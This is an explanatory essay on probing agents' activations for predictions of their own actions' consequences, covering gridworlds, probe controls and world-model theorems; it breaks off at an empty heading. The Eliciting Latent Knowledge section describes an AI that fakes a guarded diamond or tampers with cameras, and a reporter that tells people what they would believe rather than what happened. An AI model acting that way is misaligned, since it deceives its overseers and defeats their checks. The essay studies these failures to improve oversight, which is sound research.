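# Probing trained agents for the predicted consequences of their own actions

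## What would it mean to read an agent's predicted consequences?

In machine learning, an agent is a trained network that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess network, a robot controller, or a language model that edits software and runs the tests. An agent that acts well over many steps may internally compute what its actions will lead to, or it may have learned good habits that need no such computation. Researchers often can't tell which from its behaviour, so they look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They train a probe, a small separate model, to read a chosen quantity from those numbers. If the agent's own actions will bring about that quantity, the probe is an attempt to read the agent's predicted consequences.

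Trying to read an agent's predicted consequences matters most when an action is hard to undo. People who oversee the agent would like to know about the damage beforehand, and whether the agent predicted it too. An agent that fails to foresee a harm needs better knowledge of the world, but that won't help if it foresees the harm and acts anyway.

### A box, a corner and two agents

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built a set of small test worlds called gridworlds, where an agent moves one cell at a time on a board of square cells. In one of them, a box stands between the agent and its goal cell. Walking into the box pushes it one cell further if that cell is empty. The agent can push the box down into a corner and take the short route to the goal, or it can take longer by walking round and pushing the box to the right.

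A box pushed into a corner stays there permanently, because the agent would have to stand where the wall is to push it out. The idea for the gridworld comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists the cornered box among Sokoban's trap states, positions from which the player can no longer reach the goal. In the gridworld, the agent can still reach its goal after cornering the box, so its success at the task does not depend on whether the box is stuck.

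They also differ in the scoring. Reward is the numerical signal an agent is trained to collect. Here the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. A second score, which the agent never observes, also subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that in this same world the straight push earns 45 points of visible reward and 35 on the hidden score, while the detour earns 43 on both.

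An agent's policy maps what it observes to probabilities over actions, such as 97% for down and 1% for each other direction. Value is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, or from an action in a state. If the agent's estimates are accurate, it assigns a value of 45 to starting down the short route and 43 to starting the detour.

Suppose two agents both push the box down. A habit agent has learned over many episodes that moving down from the start earns reward, and its activations contain nothing about where the box will end up. A forecasting agent computes that the push will leave the box stuck in the corner, but pushes anyway because its reward does not depend on the box. Both agents make the same moves. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents on their test worlds and found that both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden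 scores wherever the two differed, a result that is consistent with either kind of agent.

A language model's moves don't show whether it foresees their consequences either. Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash play the box world. Both typically took the straight push when prompted to reason step by step or given a chance to reflect on the reward alone. When they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, they typically switched to the detour, following rules they had written from experience. One rule was "X cells are directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous". The rule works on this board but doesn't mention corners or stuck boxes, so a model that only follows it makes the same moves as one that foresees the box getting stuck.

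Changing the board would expose some of these differences. If the corner lay to the right of the box, the rule about entering from the north would lead to the wrong move. But a forecasting agent whose reward ignores the box would still corner boxes on every board where that was quicker, just as a habit agent trained on all those boards would. Their behaviour would not show which agent predicts what happens to the box, because the forecasting agent does not act on that prediction.

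### Five things a probe might find

If a probe trained on the agent's activations just before the push correctly predicts that the box will be stuck, it may be decoding any of five quantities.

| Quantity | In the box world, just before the push |
|---|---|
| Present state | The box is directly below the agent, with an empty corner cell beneath it |
| Next action | Down |
| Planned action | A later turn to the right, toward the goal |
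| Predicted outcome | The box will be in the corner and will stay there |
| Predicted reward | 45 points |

On this one board, each of the five is enough to give the probe's answer. An agent whose next action is down will corner the box, so a probe that has found only "down" scores perfectly. So does a probe that has found the value estimate, since 45 goes with a cornered box and 43 with a free one. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence of which one it has found until the experimenter varies the board. Suppose the experimenter opens up the floor below the corner, so that the agent could walk round and push the box back up. The next action, the later turn and the 45 points stay the same, and only the outcome and the walls that produce it change. A probe that still answers correctly has found more than the action or the reward.

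The walls remain a difficulty because they are part of the present state. In a world without chance, the present state and the agent's actions determine the outcome, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work it out from these alone. The simplest control is an observation baseline, which is a probe trained on the agent's raw input instead of its activations. If the baseline predicts the outcome as well as the original probe does, the activations have added nothing.

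Planned actions and predicted outcomes are easy to confuse, since a plan is usually a plan to bring something about. A planned action is one the agent internally represents as one it will take later. A predicted outcome is what the agent internally expects the world to be like after one or more actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a Sokoban agent for planned actions and for something close to predicted outcomes. For every square, they asked whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The first question concerns the agent's own movements, while the second concerns where boxes will go but also describes the agent's action. Being stuck is a further kind of fact. It concerns every push the agent could ever attempt, so a probe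 could read each upcoming push correctly without revealing whether anything is stuck.

### How researchers read activations and test their use

Most probes in this field are linear. A linear probe takes the activations at some point in the network as a list of numbers *g*. For each possible answer *k*, such as "stuck" or "free", it has a list of weights *w_k* of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, *w_k · g*, then picks the answer with the highest score. The experimenter runs the agent for many episodes, labels each moment with what later happened, fits the weights to those labels while leaving the agent unchanged, and tests the probe on new episodes. Experimenters use such a simple probe because it can do little reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already computed most of what the answer requires.

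A common measure of success for a yes-or-no quantity is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe scores three runs that end with a stuck box at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two runs that end with a free box at 0.6 and 0.2, the stuck run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a stuck and a free run. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Pooling different tasks can inflate the figure, because a probe that only recognises easy tasks will rank their mostly successful runs above the rest. Within-task AUROC avoids this by comparing only successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Bush and colleagues used a different measure, macro F1, because their probes had five possible answers and most squares had the label "never". For each answer,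 F1 combines the fraction of the probe's uses of that answer that are correct with the fraction of true cases it identifies. Macro F1 averages this over the answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

The best-known success of such probes is in decoding the present state of a world. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue written records of Othello games with legal moves. The model never received a picture of the board, yet non-linear probes could read the current position from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it labels each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding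 to seven language models. An Othello position follows entirely from the moves already made, so decoding it shows only that a network keeps track of its world, which is the top row of the table.

A successful probe, even of a predicted outcome, does not establish that the agent uses what the probe found. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the agent's computation. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those from another input and measure how much the output changes. In the box world, one would run the agent on the board with open floor below and record its activations. One would then run it twice on the board with the closed corner, once normally and once with a chosen set of activations overwritten by the recorded ones, letting the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of moving down differs between these two runs, the choice depended on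 something in those activations that differs between the boards.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied this method to chess positions that differ in one small detail, such as an added piece. They picked details that change the best move but have little effect on a weaker network's output. They measured the effect as the fall in the best move's log odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. A fall of 1 takes a move from 50% to about 27%.

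A probe could find the forecasting agent's prediction, but patching would miss it. Although the agent's activations encode that the box will get stuck, the push does not depend on that information, so swapping it in or out leaves the move unchanged. Patching would correctly show that the prediction plays no part in the choice.

### Paths the agent takes and paths it does not

"The box will be stuck" can be an on-policy prediction, about what will happen given what the agent will actually do, or a counterfactual one, about what would happen if the agent took an action it does not take. One counterfactual prediction is that the box would stay free if the agent went round and pushed it to the right.

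On-policy and counterfactual predictions need different data. For on-policy predictions, the experimenter lets the agent run and records what happens. Bush and colleagues' labels are on-policy, since nobody can assign them until the episode is over. To label a counterfactual, the experimenter has to copy the environment at the moment of choice, force the other move, and decide what comes next, because "if it pushed right" might mean pushing right and then resuming the usual policy, or pushing right and then following some other fixed plan. On-policy probes take much less work, but an agent could choose a push first and only afterwards compute, as a by-product, that the box will get stuck. To choose between two routes by their consequences, an agent must also predict what would happen on the route it rejects.

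Look-ahead means using representations of later moves to choose the present one, along at least one line of play. An agent looks ahead if it moves down now partly because it represents its later turn toward the goal. Search is look-ahead that compares several lines of play, so a searching agent would also represent the detour and compare its 43 points with the 45. Jenner and colleagues say that their chess experiments test only for look-ahead along a single line. Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They also warn that an agent can play as if it were planning when it isn't.

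### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made an influential safety case for reading predictions in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes in a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the AI took those actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would approve of. The predictions are counterfactual, since the AI executes only one of the many sequences it considers.

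Some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted videos look fine. The argument is that the predictor could hardly forecast these videos correctly without somehow representing the tampering. To extract that information, one could train a separate component, called a reporter, on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample with two possible reporters. One translates what the predictor has worked out about the room, and the other computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so the training data cannot favour the honest one.

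A probe is a reporter in this sense and has the same problem. If people label the box world using a camera whose picture an agent could freeze, a probe fitted to their labels may find the prediction "the picture will show a free box" as easily as "the box will be free". In gridworlds and games, experimenters avoid this by taking labels from the program that runs the world, but no such program exists for most of the outcomes people worry about.

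The information may not be there to find. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this problem with an example from number theory. The Fermat test for whether *n* is prime picks a smaller number *a* and checks whether *a* raised to the power *n* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers, and the calculation doesn't show which kind of number has passed. Similarly, a predictor might forecast good-looking pictures with no practical way to tell real successes from faked ones, and then no amount of interpretability would help. Better primality tests do exist, and the post's author knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms defy every efficient test. But he gives only about a 20% chance that a general result about distinguishing mechanisms efficiently is both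 true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

A box in a corner is far from that worst case, since the outcome is simple and a linear probe has a fair chance of working. But the box world is harder than the vault in one respect. The vault's predictor outputs a forecast, and training has made that forecast accurate. Alignment Research Center notes that a predictive model may also arise inside a learned policy, and most agents in use are learned policies. The box-pushing agent outputs a direction, and training rewarded it for reaching the goal quickly, never for correctly predicting what would happen to the box, so it may have no forecast to read.

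## Must a capable agent predict the consequences of its actions?

The box-pushing agent might still need a forecast to act well. Researchers have long disagreed about this. Conant and Ashby (1970) titled their theorem *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence without representation* that the world is its own best model, so an agent can respond directly to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 1970 theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, but that policy could be to do the same thing in every state.

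Their own paper, titled *General agents need world models* in its conference version, is the later of two attempts at Google DeepMind to prove something stronger. Both start from how well an agent performs and derive what it must have learned.

### Adapting to a changed world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep performing well after the world changes. For example, a network might diagnose a disease from a symptom. An outbreak could make the disease more common, or a new painkiller could hide the symptom. Suppose the network knows which change has happened and always makes the best possible diagnosis. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this sort, the agent's decisions under a large enough set of changes determine a causal model, meaning which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The proof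 mixes changes in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the best decision flips. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missed.

This theorem does not cover the consequences of the agent's own actions. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not influence the parts of the world that determine the score, just as a diagnosis does not change who has the disease. That excludes the usual reinforcement learning setting, where actions change the state and the state determines the reward. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up called *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" is the excluded case, in which a decision affects the score through the environment.

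### Pursuing many goals in one world

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that are competent at many goals in a fixed world where actions have effects. Here, a world model is a set of transition probabilities. Each is the chance *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, so the model covers more than Othello-GPT's record of the current board.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. It is a goal-conditioned policy, which means it chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far, and it does so without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n*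 is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance. With a failure rate *δ* of 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

From these assumptions they prove that the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

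√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have learned an accurate model if it keeps the same failure rate on deep enough goals. If an outcome is certain or impossible, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the estimate is exact.

### Ten pushes on a door

Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a door that falls shut after every attempt, and a push opens it with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this number can recover it by setting the robot's goals:

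1. Give the robot a goal with two branches. It can step left now and then have the door open at most *k* times in its next ten pushes, or step right now and have the door open more than *k* times.
2. Record whether its first step is left or right.
3. Repeat this for every *k* from 0 to 10, and find the smallest *k* at which it steps left.
4. Divide that *k* by ten.

The robot cannot change the odds that the door opens. On either branch, the best it can do is keep returning to the door and pushing, so its chance of success is the binomial probability of that many openings in ten independent tries.

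| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches at *k* = 7, which gives the correct probability, 7/10. (The published algorithm subtracts one half from *k* first, which gives 0.65.) A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because it has one subgoal for the first step and two for each push. The error bound for an optimal robot is therefore √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.14. With a hundred pushes, it falls to about 0.05. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could step left as early as *k* = 6, since 35% is more than half of 65%, or wait until *k* = 8, so its choices only narrow the probability to between 0.6 and 0.8. The measurement uses only the robot's first step, so the robot never has to push the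 door.

The procedure can miss rare outcomes. If a push has a 0.5% chance of jamming the door, there is a 61% chance of no jam in a hundred pushes, so an optimal robot bets on no jams, just as it would if jams were impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth need not have learned about such transitions, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about rare accidents.

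The goals in this procedure are also cumbersome, since the two branches together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. For example, the robot might choose between the door staying shut once (30%) and the door opening several times in a row. An optimal robot prefers three openings in a row (34%) to the door staying shut once, but prefers the door staying shut once to four openings in a row (24%). These two choices place the probability of the door opening between 0.68 and 0.72.

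Richens and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200. For agents that had learned from only 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 at every depth, presumably because they had little knowledge to recover. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still worked on average. But every agent was model-based, meaning it stored explicit estimates of the transition probabilities and computed its choices from them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that the designers built in, but not how well it works on agents without one.

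### Why immediate goals are not enough

The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Suppose the robot can push or pull, and its only goal is to have the door open at the next moment. It needs to know only which action is more likely to work. If pulling works 10% of the time, pushing is the best choice whether it works 70% of the time or 20%, so the robot's choice does not reveal either probability. Richens and colleagues prove this in general by imagining a world in which all actions have the same effects, so that every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

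Longer goals avoid this because they make the agent compare two bets on the same unknown number. If it prefers "more than 6 out of 10" to "at most 6", its choice shows which side of a threshold the door's probability is on, and varying the threshold locates the probability. The robot with immediate goals may also know the door's exact odds, but its choices don't require that knowledge.

### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

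Many real agents choose partly at random, see only part of their world, and do well on average while failing at some goals. Cifuentes extends the theorem to random choices, provided that the failure rate is below one half, because an agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on the average loss over a set of bets. The loss on a bet is the probability of choosing the worse branch, multiplied by the relative gap between the branches. At *k* = 5 the door's branches have chances of 85% and 15%, a relative gap of 0.82, so a robot whose loss on this bet is at most 5% chooses the worse branch at most 6% of the time. When the odds are this lopsided, the robot's choices therefore still show which branch is better, even if it randomises.

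The two papers appear to conflict on hidden states. Cifuentes proves that the probabilities can still be recovered even if the agent cannot tell any of the states apart, while Nayebi argues that good performance no longer determines them. The results differ because Cifuentes' goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes agrees that if goals refer only to observations, the agent need not know the underlying world. Nayebi works with predictions about observations and proves the weaker result that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require different predictions.

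Cifuentes also notes that the proof's goals require little skill. They have no deadline, so after the first step the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed. He adds that penalising delay might make the theorem false.

The recovered probabilities cover actions the agent would never choose, so they can support counterfactual predictions, such as how likely the door is to open if the robot pulls. Nayebi shows that they do not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. If a push has just failed, they don't determine whether a pull at that moment would have worked.

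### From behaviour to activations

Richens and colleagues see their theorem as support for interpretability research. They argue that because a network's policy is a function of its activations, the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model. This is of limited help to a probe, because the experimenter recovered 0.7 by combining the robot's answers to eleven goals. While the robot processes any one goal, its activations only have to determine a single step to the left or right.

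A robot could instead store a table of eleven answers, "right" for *k* from 0 to 6 and "left" for *k* from 7 to 10. The experimenter would still recover 0.7 from its answers, but no entry contains that probability, and the robot looks up each answer without computing anything about the door. A probe on its activations during the *k* = 3 bet could find "right" but nothing about how often the door opens. The world model is implicit in the table as a whole. In a neural network, the equivalent of the table is the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed from one decision to the next.

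A table would be unworkable for an agent that could pursue every goal, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Such an agent probably has to reuse some common quantity, such as the door's odds, across goals, which gives some reason to expect an internal prediction. But this argument assumes efficient storage, which the theorem does not. The proof for each transition also needs only about as many goals as there are attempts, few enough for a table. Even if the agent does reuse a common quantity, it might take a form that a linear probe cannot read.

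Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains a world model, and they say this doesn't show that the agent plans with it. They also acknowledge that probes have an advantage. If an agent knows how its world works but plans badly, a probe might find knowledge that its choices do not reveal.

### Agents trained for one task

The theorem implies much less about an agent with a single task. A standard chess network takes no goal as input, so an experimenter cannot offer it a bet, and its policy for one task carries far less information than a policy for many. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that fixes one action in each state carries at most 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits, while a world model would need outcome probabilities for 100 combinations of state and action. A language-model agent accepts goals in words, so an experimenter could offer it the bets, but a good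 record at repairing software would not establish a low failure rate across all goals of a given depth.

Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test. The box-pushing agent's visible reward doesn't depend on the box, so nothing in its training tests whether it can tell a stuck box from a free one.

The box world also violates the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other, because the box can't be moved out of a corner. Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes, and Nayebi (in his result on recovering probabilities) all rely on this assumption because their goals require repeated attempts. Resetting the board after each attempt would allow repetition, but the experimenter would then need an agent that pursues goals across many episodes, such as cornering the box in more than seven of the next ten. The box-pushing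 agent has only ever had one goal, and it starts afresh in every episode.

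## When does a successful probe show that the agent makes a prediction?

Even if a probe of the box-pushing agent correctly predicts every stuck box, the agent may not be making a prediction, because a powerful enough probe could compute the outcome itself. The box world involves no chance, so if the agent always takes its most probable move, a fixed rule *F* determines each state from the one before. A probe that learned to apply *F* ten times would predict the board ten moves later just as well from an image of the current board as from the agent's activations.

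In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) likewise argue that if a language network's representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Activations also can't contain more information about the future than the input does, because the network computes them from the input. If the agent has a memory, its input is everything it has observed so far. The useful question is therefore how easily a probe can predict the future from the activations, and what to compare that with.

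*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes "how easily" precise. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains the enemy's plans even if nobody can break the cipher. The paper instead measures information relative to a family of readers, such as all linear probes. The usable information in activations *Z* about an outcome *Y* is

*I*(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*),

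where *H*(*Y*) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best reader in the family when it sees nothing, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the same reader family's best result when it sees *Z*.

For example, suppose a gate opens when the agent steps on a plate, but only if exactly one of two switches is up. A linear probe on the raw switch positions can only add up the switches' separate contributions. Neither switch alone favours either outcome, so the probe does best by always giving the gate a 50% chance of opening, and the usable information is zero. If the agent's network has computed whether the switches differ, a linear probe on its activations can predict the outcome perfectly, and the usable information is one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such a computation creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

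### Six controls

Readable activations can have several causes besides a prediction. Each of the usual controls addresses one of them.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Observation baseline | Fits the same kind of probe to the agent's raw input | The outcome was just as easy to read before the network did anything |
| Randomly initialised network | Fits the probe to an untrained copy of the network | The architecture makes the outcome readable without any learning |
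| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the outcomes at random and fits the probe again | A fault in the procedure produces high scores for any labels |
| Control task | Gives each recurring item, such as a square, a random but permanent answer | The probe has enough capacity to memorise the answers |
| Capacity limit | Uses a linear probe or one with few weights | The probe carries out a long computation itself |
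| Grouped split | Keeps all steps of an episode and all variants of a level on the same side of the train/test split | The probe recognises cases it has already seen |

The untrained copy matters because random weights can, by chance, compute features that a probe can use. If each switch is coded as 1 for up and 0 for down, a unit that adds the two switches, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero outputs 1 when both are up and 0 otherwise. The sum of the switches minus twice this unit's output equals 1 exactly when the gate will open. A layer with many random units usually allows a similar combination, which a linear probe can find. Jenner and colleagues used an untrained network as a baseline for their chess probe.

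Shuffling labels works best as a control when it preserves any cue the experimenter wants to discount. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching in a given state recovers the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so probes trained on the shuffled labels can still use this cue. The probes trained on real labels still have a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

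Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed a language network for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and then for random tags, with one fixed tag per word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with an additional layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network. Cutting that layer to 10 units lowered the random score to 80.6% and hardly changed the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike the real task because the best solution to them is pure memorisation. A probe with a low control score therefore memorises badly, but it may still compute a simple rule.

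Limiting the probe's capacity addresses this more directly. Bush and colleagues, who also ran an observation baseline on Sokoban boards, used probes with as few as 160 weights, 32 for each of five answers. Researchers can also choose a target that the probe cannot compute. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained small networks on sequences of random numbers, where the sine of ten times the present number affects only later outputs. The number and this sine are almost uncorrelated, so a linear probe cannot derive the sine from the number. The probe could still read the sine from the activations after the first layer.

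In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to output the fourth state of Conway's Game of Life from the first. The game is a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules. They then applied the network's own output stage to its intermediate activations, rather than fitting a probe to the states they wanted to read. With additional training that encouraged readable activations, the decoded pictures matched the true second and third states almost every time (a score of 0.99, against 0.56 without that training), although the network had never received those states as targets. The method failed on a larger chess network.

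Grouped splits, which keep related steps together in either the training set or the test set, are easy to overlook. If an episode has thirty steps and ends with a stuck box, all thirty have the same label and nearly the same board. A random split puts some of these steps in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe can score well just by recognising the episode. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) groups by task, because a task's difficulty also helps predict whether a run will fail.

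The choice of baseline can change how far ahead a model appears to predict. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four language models write stories and probed them for the type of each coming event, such as a change in a relationship. The probes did better than a baseline based on how common each type is for at least the next four events. They did clearly better than predictors that had only the text so far for just the next event. This second comparison is demanding because the predictors used representations from another trained network, which may have done some forecasting of its own.

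### Position plus move

A probe can pass all six controls on an agent that predicts nothing. Take an open board twelve columns wide, and suppose the agent's activations include its column *p* and the sideways effect *m* of its next move: +1 for right, −1 for left, 0 for up or down. An agent needs something like these just to act. Its next column is *p* + *m*. A linear probe can find it by giving each column *k* the score

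2*k*(*p* + *m*) − *k*²,

which is highest when *k* equals *p* + *m*. In column 4 with a move to the right, columns 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe picks 5. It is right on every new board, but the addition happens in the probe. The agent has only worked out where it is and which way to go.

A probe on the activations can beat the observation baseline, and so seem to show foresight, simply because the activations encode the agent's next action. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the middle ten columns and to move in any of the four directions, and that a linear probe on the raw board cannot decode the move. Then the present column alone accounts for 94% of the variance in the next column, and the activations account for 100%. The remaining 6% comes entirely from the next action.

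Some experimenters predict the change instead of the future state. *PonderPounce-WM* (2026) scores its probes of a robot controller against a forecast of no change. On the grid, this removes the 94% that comes from predicting no change, but the move still accounts for all of the change. Giving the baseline the action as well as the observation fixes this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a corresponding measure of how much usable information the activations add to another variable. On the grid, that variable would be the board and the move together, and the activations would add no usable information.

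The shortcut also works over several moves. If the activations contain the next five planned moves, a linear probe can add them to the current position to get the agent's position five moves later. This fails when a wall blocks a move, because the agent stays where it is while the sum puts it one cell further on. Testing a probe only on blocked moves is therefore an easy first check for the shortcut.

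### Same actions, different results

A stronger design compares cases where the agent's surroundings and actions are the same but the delayed results differ. In a deterministic world, something in the present must differ too, so the experimenter varies something that doesn't affect the agent's moves. For example, the agent might walk the same ten steps on two boards, with the two-switch gate closing behind it on only one of them. Any probe that relies on the agent's position, next action or planned moves must give the same answer for both boards, so it is right exactly half the time. Over many such pairs, a probe that relies on a single switch does no better.

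Sion (2026, *Before the Choice*) arrived at a design of this kind after two failures. Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, was given the written rules of a small branching world and chose between routes A and B. Sion probed the model's activations just before it answered, looking for the second state along the route it was about to reject. This tests counterfactual prediction. The worlds came in pairs with different correct answers. The probe was correct for both worlds in 2.0% of the pairs, which is about chance, while a baseline using simple text features and the model's choice was correct for both in 19.5%.

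The probe was poor, since it could not even identify names printed in the prompt. A better probe reached 69%, but each world had only two states two steps from the start, one on each route. A probe could therefore identify the state on the chosen route and pick the other by elimination. Sion tested that strategy directly, and it reached 82%.

In the final design, the rejected route forks into a dead end and a path that reaches a reward. Paired worlds swap the two while the model's choice, the candidate names and the activations for those names stay identical. A decoder without access to the changed rules cannot exceed 50%. The probe got 52.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The same method identified which path continued on the chosen route with 75.6% accuracy, so it could decode some future outcomes. Sion had set such positive controls in advance, and had declared an earlier null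 result inconclusive because the probe failed one of them. The result is evidence against an easily readable forecast of the rejected route, but only for one model and one point in its computation.

Forcing the agent's actions can separate an action from an outcome that always accompanies it under a fixed policy. In the box world, "down" and "stuck" always coincide until the experimenter overrides some moves at random. A network that sees only the board has no information about a coming override, so its forecast should still concern the move it chose, and a good probe will fail to predict the outcome of a forced move. A language-model agent receives its earlier actions as text, so the experimenter can insert an action the agent did not choose and check whether the decoded outcome changes before the environment responds.

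Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, forced single words in this way. For example, the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". When they forced the wrong article, such as "a" here, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30–40% of cases, so a model can keep a planned word even after an action that conflicts with it.

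### When the agent is wrong

A probe for what the agent expects should be wrong whenever the agent is. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 boards, an agent correctly predicts whether the box will get stuck, and on the other 100 it is wrong. A perfect probe of its expectations matches the actual outcome on 900 boards, while a probe that works out the outcome from the present state can match it on all 1,000. The second probe is more accurate but has not found a prediction made by the agent, and only the 100 misjudged boards reveal this.

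The agent's mistake has to concern something visible in its input. If the experimenter secretly changes the rules so that boxes slide further, the agent's input and activations before the push stay the same. Every probe fitted earlier, including the observation baseline, then gives the same output as before, so the test cannot distinguish them. A suitable mistake would be overlooking a wall that the board clearly shows. The experimenter should also fit the probe only on boards the agent judges correctly, because fitting it to actual outcomes on misjudged boards would train it to correct the agent. Expectation and outcome agree on the correctly judged boards, just as the two reporters for the diamond vault agree on simple cases, but they differ on the misjudged boards.

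It is hard to know what the agent expected. Jenner and colleagues discarded the chess puzzles their network failed to solve, because there was no reason to think it represented the best line in those puzzles, and it would be difficult to show that it represented another line without knowing which one. Sion excluded the 1,000 of 4,800 test worlds in which the model chose the worse route. Both decisions are reasonable, but they remove many of the cases that this test needs. In a gridworld, an agent's behaviour can give some evidence of what it expected. If an agent walks all the way round a box and then pushes it against a wall, it probably expected the box to move.

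### What interventions add

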